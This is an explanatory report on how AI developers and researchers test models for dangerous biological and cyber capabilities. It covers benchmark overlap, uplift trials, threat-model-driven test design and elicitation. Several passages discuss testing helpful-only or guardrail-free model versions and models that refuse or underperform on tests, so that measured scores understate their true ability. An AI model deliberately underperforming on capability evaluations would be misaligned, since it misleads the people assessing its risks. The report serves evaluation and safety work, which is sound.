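If the sensitivity is set at 3 for illustration, testers would miss 5% of models one unit past the threshold and 30% of models 0.4 units past it, which are the two miss rates in the example above. The same tests could therefore justify releasing a model without safeguards if the only worry were a large jump in ability, but they could be worthless for ruling out a small one.

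### A second test, or the same test again

After a low score on the well-prompted test, the developer might run a second test to be surer. Suppose the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, so a capable model that scored low on the first test is no more likely than any other capable model to score low on the second, and likewise for incapable models. A second low score then divides the odds by 16 again, bringing them to 1 to 1,024, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

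Suppose instead that the second test is a near-copy of the first. Of the capable models that scored low on the first test, 90% also score low on the second, as do 95% of the incapable models that scored low on the first. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 95%, or about 0.95, so the chance that the model is capable falls only from 1.54% to 1.46%. A reader who saw two low scores and assumed that the tests were independent would underestimate this chance by a factor of about 15.

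A high score on the second test would also matter less if that test were a near-copy of the first. On an independent test, a high score would raise the chance from 1.5% to 6.9%, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards after all. On the near-copy, it would raise the chance only to 3.0%. After a low first score, no result on the near-copy can change the decision, so the developer should spend the time on something else.

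Tests often share errors because testers reuse the same prompts, question format, graders or version of the model. For example, if the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was weaker than the released model, that skewed the judgement of every specialist who tested it, and in the same direction. A larger panel would have reduced the effect of individual opinions but would not have corrected this error.

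Nobody can measure shared errors directly for dangerous capabilities, because there are too few models that everyone agrees are dangerous. A reviewer can still ask why the first test might have been wrong and whether the second would be wrong for the same reason. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which proposes principles for designing biosecurity benchmarks, recommends that tasks together cover diverse capabilities and the separate steps of a route to harm. Tests designed this way are less likely to be near-copies of one another.

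### How far benchmarks repeat one another

Researchers have measured the overlap between public benchmarks by putting the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance, the spread between models. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, this sum, often called the general factor, accounts for most of the variance.

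Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding, professional work and other skills, using 96 configurations, each a single model at one effort setting. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not fully independent evidence either.

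The share is smaller in some other collections. It is about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated the missing scores. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a formula for the effective number of dimensions in a set of tests. It divides the square of the summed dimension sizes by the sum of the squared sizes. Applied to Zhu's results, it gives fewer than 1.6 dimensions for twelve benchmarks.

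Some of this overlap comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will rank models from different years in much the same order. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, found that scores on popular benchmarks were highly correlated with model scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the general factor in an older leaderboard appears to be a stand-in for scale. According to Zhu, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

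For newer models, whose size is mostly secret, Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The general factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to show whether the fall was real. Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among four models released since September 2024. With so few models in the later group, this is a hint at most. But a developer usually compares a new model with its recent rivals and predecessors, and benchmark results may well differ more for those models than the headline figures suggest.

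A high correlation between scores does not prove that tests share errors, because two perfect tests of the same dangerous capability would also agree completely. Benchmarks can share an error when they measure general ability but the developer wants to know about something narrower, such as whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory work. If the model is better at coaching than its general ability suggests, all twelve benchmarks will understate its coaching ability. A reviewer should therefore treat them as one piece of evidence, which shows roughly how strong the model is overall.

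The strength of that one piece of evidence depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers cannot raise one skill without raising the others. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers improve them together because customers want them all. General benchmarks would be good evidence about a dangerous capability in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer could train a model heavily on cybersecurity and raise its hacking ability far above what its general score would predict.

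Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent view in a small second dimension, on which Claude models stood out as strong at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Zhu's results fit a mixture of the two views. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in held-out tests of professional work and tool use, and a three-factor summary predicted 81%, though the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. So the average misses little across ordinary benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it misses equally little for dangerous capabilities.

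A general capabilities score can leave out a specific domain, such as cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's general capabilities index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to make a cyber version. An earlier cyber index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months.

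Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Some of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, and because they shared this flaw, their agreement was weak evidence. The gap between the models became clear on newer benchmarks that were further from saturation.

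Zhu proposes two checks for whether a new benchmark adds anything. In the structural check, the analyst removes the effect of release date from every score and looks for a factor that separates the new benchmark from the general one. In the predictive check, the analyst leaves the new benchmark out and tries to predict its scores from the others, first with a simple average and then with several factors. If several factors predict no better than the average, and the analyst finds no separating factor in the structural check, the new benchmark is probably measuring general progress again.

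A benchmark whose scores are hard to predict from other benchmarks may still be useless for judging risk, since random noise is also hard to predict. Zhu recommends checking a benchmark against an outside criterion when it tests an ability that the existing set does not cover. For a biological question set, the criterion could be whether scores predict what novices achieve in an uplift trial.

### Easy tests to rule out, hard tests to rule in

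If a model fails a test that is much easier than causing harm, it probably cannot cause the harm, but a model that passes may still be unable to cause it. Passing a hard, realistic test is strong evidence of danger, while failing one is only weak evidence of safety because many capable models would fail too. The table gives invented numbers for both kinds of test, again starting from a 20% chance.

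| Test and result | Capable models with this result | Incapable models with this result | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, fail | 1% | 40% | 1/40 | 0.6% |
| Easy test, pass | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 29% |
| Hard realistic test, fail | 50% | 99% | about 1/2 | 11% |
| Hard realistic test, pass | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, illustrates a rule-out with an imaginary developer. The developer's test has multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with an undergraduate science background score 60%. Before running the test, the developer registers with an outside party how it will interpret the model's score. A score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because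 answering these questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more will count as only minor evidence that the model has that ability, and will lead to further testing.

The imaginary developer mainly doubts the relevance of the questions, since roughly 30% of them concern techniques that most attackers would probably not use. These questions could undermine the rule-out. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gets 25% on them and 73% on the rest. Its overall score is just under 59%, which is below the line even though it did well on the relevant questions. The developer could guard against this by applying the line to the relevant questions separately.

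The strength of the evidence also depends on where the developer sets the line. If the developer raised it to 80%, more of the incapable models would fall below it, but so would more of the capable ones, and a score below the line would usually count for less. Reducing the score to pass or fail also discards information, because 20% on this test would be much more reassuring than 59%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends evaluations that capture gradual improvement, for instance by giving credit for milestones within a long task.

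Whether the easy or the hard test is more useful depends on whether the chance starts above or below the 5% decision line. In the table it starts at 20%, so the developer must already apply safeguards. Either result on the hard test would leave the chance above 5%, but failure on the easy test would change the decision. If the chance had started at 2%, a pass on the hard test would raise it to about 50%, and the developer would need safeguards, while a pass on the easy test would raise it only to about 3%.

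An evaluation can never completely rule out a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, because testers may miss a capability that is present. It allows that evaluations could settle whether attackers can misuse a model if testers were consistently better than attackers at bringing out its abilities. The reassuring rows in the table depend on the same condition. The 1% figure for capable models that fail the easy test is credible only if the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

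### Three cyber tests compared

Demanding tests are also expensive, so regulators have to decide how much testing to require. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Under EU law, those requirements must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest four criteria for judging whether an evaluation is informative enough to require. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, be closely tied to the risk and follow sound measurement practice.

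They apply these ideas to an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compare three ways of testing for this:

- HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. Testers insert flaws into code and show the model the relevant segments, which real attackers would not have. Failure is therefore informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more kinds of task, so testers can see where a model fails. They have to set up and coordinate several systems to run it.
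- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that none of HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym makes the others unnecessary, because each can reach some level of effectiveness with less burden than the other two. A regulator might therefore start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the other two only if there were signs of higher risk. This is the same reasoning as in the table above.

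The comparison mostly treats the methods as alternatives, but a regulator who already has one result needs to know what a second would add. If a model has passed HonestCyberEval, BountyBench would probably add a good deal, because a model that relied on being shown the right code would not have that help on BountyBench.

CyberGym's place at the top of the ladder already looks out of date. Four months after the comparison appeared, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated CyberGym. The best score in the August 2026 review *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* is 83.6, but scores can stop being informative well below 100 if some tasks are faulty. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague and suspected that unclear instructions lowered scores further.

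A second problem with using CyberGym for a rule-in is that, in the form Epoch describes, the model receives a description of each flaw and has to write code that makes the program crash. An attacker looking for unknown flaws has no such description, so even a very high score is weaker evidence about this attacker than the method's position in the comparison suggests.

### If the numbers are guesses

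One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the inputs. The prior comes from expert opinion, and testers cannot measure how often a test misses dangerous models unless they have a supply of them. A developer that wants to release a model could choose inputs that favour release, and the calculation would make that choice look scientific.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues accept much of this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They propose estimating cyber risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes whose probabilities depend on one another and change with new evidence. They acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable, that experts frequently disagree and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand.

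A developer that relaxes its safeguards after a low score is relying on guesses about the prior and the error rates, even if it never writes them down. Once it states them, anyone can vary them one at a time and see when the decision changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that most affect the result. They also express expert estimates as ranges to avoid false precision.

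In the invented example, a low score on the well-prompted test keeps the chance that the model is capable below 5% for any prior up to about 46%, or if only 24% of incapable models score low instead of 80%. The decision is much more sensitive to the miss rate, which is how often a capable model scores low, and changes when that rate reaches about 17%. Two experts who put the prior at 10% and 40% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement before the developer acts on a low score, but they do if they put the miss rate at 5% and 30%. The testers should spend their remaining time estimating the miss rate.

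Those limits hold only if the other numbers stay the same. A prior of 40% and a miss rate of 10% would each be acceptable alone, but together they leave a chance of 7.7% after a low score. A reviewer should also try plausible combinations of the numbers, especially pessimistic ones. If the testers can say only that the miss rate is between 5% and 30%, the low score does not justify a release without safeguards.

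The 5% line in the example is a choice, not an estimate. Jackson and colleagues hold that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, because statistics cannot answer that question. If the line were 1%, one low score would no longer be enough to release the model without safeguards, because it leaves a chance of 1.5%. Two low scores would be enough if the tests were independent, but not if the second test were a near-copy of the first.

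## Matching the test to the threat

The likelihood ratios in the last section are only as good as the test's validity. A test is valid for a risk judgement if its scores are good evidence about the harm in question, so the same test can be valid for one threat and not for another. For example, hard virology questions may show whether a model could advise a trained virologist, but reveal little about whether it could guide a beginner through the same experiment.

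### From a threat to a concerning score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* describes how to design a test so that this link holds. The first step is to identify the decision that the test will inform. In the paper's example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system, and fears that software developers with no cybersecurity background could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official then works from the threat to a score:

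1. Threat model: the attackers are insiders, developers who already work at the infrastructure they attack.
2. Bottleneck: they can program and they know the network, but they lack the skill to spread from one computer to the others.
3. Ability: the AI system would remove this bottleneck if it could write code that spreads through a network and keeps running.
4. Stand-in task: the system writes such code, and testers try it against the security products that the real infrastructure uses.
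5. Concerning score: the code spreads and does damage in 10% of attempts.

Once the official has identified the bottleneck, they can exclude several tests. General programming questions are irrelevant because the attackers can program. Tests of researching a target from outside are also irrelevant, since insiders know their target. The paper recommends testing abilities that remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

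The example's final test measures the AI system alone, although the threat is a developer working with it. A developer might repair code that fails at first, or might not know how to use code that works. The paper also uses 10% only as an illustration, so a real decision-maker would have to explain why 10% is dangerous and 5% is not.

According to the paper, a usable threshold has to meet three requirements. Testers must be able to measure it without great difficulty. There must be a reason to think a model at that level makes the threat more likely. And experts who examine the results should agree on whether the model has reached it. Experts should settle disagreements about the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute after the results arrive does far more damage.

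Thresholds in words often fail the third requirement. Anthropic's April definition of CB-2 failed it because many models met the definition on a literal reading. A numerical score is easy to check but may fail the second requirement, because a developer can choose a precise number that has no clear connection to the threat. A developer therefore usually needs a threshold in words, a score that stands for it, and an argument that connects the two.

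That argument normally has to come from expert opinion, because nobody can ethically run the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial check. Researchers would describe many tasks along common dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and test whether results on the stand-in predict results on similar tasks. For example, they might require the prediction to account for more than 25% of the variance in new results. This check would expose a stand-in that predicts nothing, but 25% is a low bar, and the dangerous task itself can never be among the tasks checked.

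### The Virology Capabilities Test and its baselines

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most common biological benchmarks in developers' reports. SecureBio built it from 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as isolating viruses and finding out why an experiment failed. The questions cover methods that could serve both research and weapons, but exclude openly hazardous material. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

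Models overtook virology experts some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on virology questions with images. The expert average for those questions is identical, so they evidently come from the same test.

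A score of 54% can support quite different conclusions, depending on the baseline. The two novice figures in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Its score | What a score of 54% then suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the internet | 22.1% | The model answers such questions better than the specialists an attacker would otherwise need |
| Earlier model (GPT-5.5) | 52.0% | The new model adds little, so an earlier judgement still holds if it was sound |
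| Novices with only the internet | 5% | The model knows things that novices cannot easily find |
| Novices with the model | 30% | Novices gain a lot from the model, but get less out of it than it can give |

Only the two novice rows together measure uplift, which is the improvement from 5% to 30%. The expert comparison is often more striking, but it doesn't show whether a novice could ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the advice. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) points out another limit, which is that the VCT measures only single exchanges. A beginner in a laboratory would need to describe problems and ask follow-up questions for weeks.

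An earlier model is a convenient baseline, but a developer that uses no other can miss a gradual increase in risk. In a hypothetical series of five releases, each model makes novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Every comparison looks harmless, yet the fifth model makes novices 61% more likely to succeed than the model that preceded the series. The developer can avoid this problem by occasionally comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as people with only the internet.

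The internet-only baseline is becoming harder to maintain because search engines now include AI answers. Testers have to block them, or the control group receives some of the help that the trial is supposed to measure. A group without AI also no longer represents what attackers have if capable models are already free to download. A developer deciding on a release needs comparisons with both an internet-only group, to measure how much AI as a whole has added, and a group with existing models, to measure how much one more release would add.

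Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial include a third condition in which the model works alone. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, they may only be passing on its answers. If they do worse, they are failing to use its full ability.

### Text tasks and laboratory work

Novices gain a lot from models in written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

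The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar result in 2025. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with the internet group. A ratio of odds can make the difference between groups sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the other group did, which is 2.7 times as many people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this result concerned writing a protocol, not producing a virus.

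*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical work. Active Site, the organisation behind the study, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

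The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. After a pipetting exercise, they tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. These three tasks, called the core sequence, modelled the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

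Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

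Because so few people finished the sequence, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a somewhat lower success rate with AI to one more than twice as high. The estimate makes a very large average effect unlikely, at least for these models and participants, but it does not establish that AI gives no uplift.

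The estimates for text and laboratory work are far apart, and their intervals do not quite overlap. The comparison is rough because Zhang measured accuracy while Hong and colleagues measured completed tasks, but the trial gives some reasons for the gap. Novices could not always tell when a model was wrong. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right things, because models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

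Some of them may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined images of their cells. But neither the number of images nor the amount of text that people exchanged with the models predicted success at growing cells, so it is unclear whether using the models better would have made much difference.

### Applying the trial to later models

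Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and it became dated almost immediately. In a METR essay, one of the trial's leaders counts four new frontier models that appeared while the trial was running. Anyone who cites the result for a model released in late 2026 has to extrapolate from models more than a year older.

The novice baseline is easier to reuse. Before they learned the results, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and both forecasts were too high. Future trials can now start from a measured success rate for novices without AI, although that rate will change if the participants or tasks do.

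Details of where people failed may also be useful. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that match the successes and failures in a trial. The DNA task is a good candidate because novices were stopped partly by on-screen work. In one task from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, a model has to design DNA fragments that assemble into a target sequence, and GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on it in April 2026. If the models of mid-2025 do badly on tasks like this and newer ones do well, the trial probably understates how much a newer model would help at this step, though novices would still have to do the bench work that follows.

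Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal version, in which a regression predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. But fitting the regression requires many trials with different models, and there is only one large trial of novices in a laboratory. METR suggests running human trials about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks used in between.

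Researchers have also not agreed on how much uplift should cause alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. If 6.6% of people finish a task without AI, a ratio of 5 means that about 33% finish with it, while a gain of 15 points means that about 22% do. A trial in which 25% of the AI group finished would exceed METR's figure but fall short of the ratio of 5.

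Uplift in a trial also does not translate directly into harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk, even for the models it tested. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, ask other people for help and be far more determined.

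SecureBio considers this the only real-world uplift study so far that is large enough, and reports that Active Site plans more studies to cover other threat models. In the summer of 2026, CSIS still cited it as the evidence on laboratory work. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define. So there is little physical evidence on novel weapons, the threat behind CB-2.

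### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. The weakest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from the obstacles that past weapons programmes met. The second is evaluation of the model on a computer, which includes both automated benchmarks and long sessions with experts. The third is real-world uplift studies, and the strongest is actual incidents and near misses. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, have no tier of their own because SecureBio regards them as a way of presenting evidence.

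SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, so even after an incident, investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference.

SecureBio argues for the second tier on the grounds that evaluations are the best evidence that is both cheap and repeatable. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a good uplift study costs millions. The gap is smaller in METR's figures. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than cost, since four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Benchmarks are still much easier to repeat on each new model.

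The ranking helps compare evidence about one threat, but it can mislead a reader who applies it across threats. A large novice trial ranks above expert red teaming, yet the red teaming may be better evidence about a threat from expert teams. SecureBio says that people who worry mainly about semi-experts may dismiss even a well-run novice trial. It also says that a trial with the wrong length, difficulty or participants can produce a reassuring result only because its design could not detect the risk.

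### Epoch AI's critique of company tests

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They found that question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies can use these benchmarks to compare models, and readers can usually see example questions. But most of the public benchmarks had saturated quickly, and Ho and Berg could not tell what this implied for real attacks.

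They considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench and WMDP, the other two common benchmarks, because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Many of WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge resemble a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks the model to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear which obstacle to an attack the test represents.

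The other evaluations were often impossible to interpret. In its trial on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic used a fivefold uplift as the threshold for significant additional risk from Claude Opus 4. The group with only internet access scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%. It also withheld the grading rules. Ho and Berg accept that companies must keep some details secret, but doubt that this explains every omission. Disclosing the range of possible scores, for example, would hardly help an attacker.

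Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. The evaluations made it plausible that amateurs could make a biological weapon with the model's help. They did not show this, but the company could not rule it out. A test can undermine a claim that a model is safe even when it is too weak to support a claim that the model is dangerous.

Some of the critique is out of date. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, but xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* now has a section on the VCT. Anthropic explains more of its thresholds in its 2026 cards than it did then. The Active Site trial provides the kind of laboratory evidence that Ho and Berg found missing.

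### Whether to wait for physical trials

Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk argue that text tests miss the most important obstacles. Much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. The Active Site result supports the sceptics, since beginners were not significantly more likely to finish with help from models that had outscored experts on text tests.

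However, the same trial weakens one of their arguments. Researchers had expected beginners to find it hard to learn to grow cells without a mentor, because the work depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it. Ho and Berg had already suspected that sceptics overstated the importance of hands-on skill. They also pointed out that many people already have access to laboratories, which weakens the argument about equipment. The trial could not test that argument because it provided the equipment.

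Others argue that developers who wait for physical proof will act too late. METR notes that there isn't enough time before a release for a long trial, and that safeguards can take months to build. If developers start building them only after a trial finds danger, people will already have been using the model for some time. SecureBio adds that missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm, so society cannot demand as much certainty here as it does when approving a drug.

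METR would accept evidence that arrives somewhat late if the developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, but it loses that option once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence before release.

The case for early action is persuasive for safeguards. The sceptics are right that developers should not report a high VCT score as proof that a model would help novices make a weapon, but such a score is a good reason to have classifiers ready. A developer that cites the Active Site trial to justify weaker safeguards has the harder case to make, because it must show that its model would help novices no more than mid-2025 models did.

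### Signs of a mismatch

A reader can often spot a poor match between test and threat without seeing the questions. CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the obstacles that remain. If a report leaves these out, the reader should be cautious about its conclusion. Other warning signs are more specific:

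- **The wrong people took part.** A trial with PhD biologists cannot show what a beginner would achieve, and a failure by beginners is weak reassurance about experts.
- **The report describes the model's score as uplift.** Without a group of people working without the model, nobody knows how much it added.
- **The test conditions differ from an attacker's.** Some developers run cyber tests without internet access for safety, although real attackers have it, so a low score may understate the risk.
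- **The tasks are only loosely related to the danger.** Several developers have used challenges from a student hacking competition called CSAW. One of them mainly requires finding a way through a maze, which is not a dangerous skill.
- **One step stands for the whole route.** A model that writes a good protocol has not obtained materials or carried out the work.
- **The baseline changes without explanation.** If one report compares a model with novices and the next compares its successor with an earlier model, a reader cannot tell whether the risk to the public has grown.
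- **The human evidence is older than the model.** The report should then show, task by task, why the newer model would not have helped the participants more.

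## Bringing out what the model can do

A measured score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. This matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that the risk is low. In the invented example used earlier, weak prompts raised the miss rate to 30%, which made the test worthless for the decision. Underestimating the model matters little when a developer applies safeguards because of a high score, since better elicitation would only strengthen the case for them.

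A model's first score on a test can be far below what it can achieve. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave it a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and returns the results to it, and it exploited 71% of those flaws with one attempt and 100% with several.

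Testers make six choices that affect how much of a model's ability they see. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each, for a developer that wants to use a low score as reassurance.

| Choice | Reasonable minimum | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Test the released version, or run the same automated tests on both versions and publish both sets of scores | The released version does better wherever both versions took the same test |
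| Helpful-only version | Use one for every topic the model refuses, count the remaining refusals and compare both versions on harmless tasks | Refusals or vague answers on dangerous topics, from a model that does similar harmless work well |
| Tools and prompting | Supply the tools an attacker would have, and try several prompts on practice tasks first | A small change of prompt or software moves the score a long way |
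| Attempts | Make several per task, and report both the average and the share of tasks solved at least once | Results vary widely between attempts |
| Tokens and time | Test at several budgets, and keep raising them until the score levels off | Many attempts stop at the limit, or the score is still rising at the largest budget |
| Later improvements | State a margin between the score and the danger line | The developer rules out a capability with a score just below the line |

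### Testing the right version

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and testing often starts before the final one exists. Readers can struggle to tell which snapshot produced a score. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says at the start of its findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores for chemical and biological risks came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Labelling every score with the snapshot that produced it would remove the confusion.

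For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. This cautious approach suits ruling out a dangerous capability, because any error is likely to make the model look more dangerous than it is. It works less well for comparing models, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which unfairly raises the score of a model with more snapshots relative to one with fewer.

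A helpful-only version of a model may still refuse some tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic found that the helpful-only versions of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did badly on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Removing refusals may also give a model weaknesses that the released version doesn't have. Testers can look for these by giving both versions the same harmless tasks, which neither should refuse.

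Outside testers can make that comparison only if the developer gives them both versions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its guardrails), the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its tools. A tester with access only to the public product would struggle to tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it.

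### Tools, prompts and attempts

Nobody knows in advance how much better tools will help. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compares Opus 5 in two harnesses (the software around a model). On short biology tasks, Opus 5 was slightly more accurate in one harness but used far more resources. That gain was tiny compared with the jump for GPT-4 Turbo.

A routine software update to a test can change which model looks stronger. Before September, Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. After the update, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. By the same reasoning, a gap of three or four points between two models on this test is not meaningful either.

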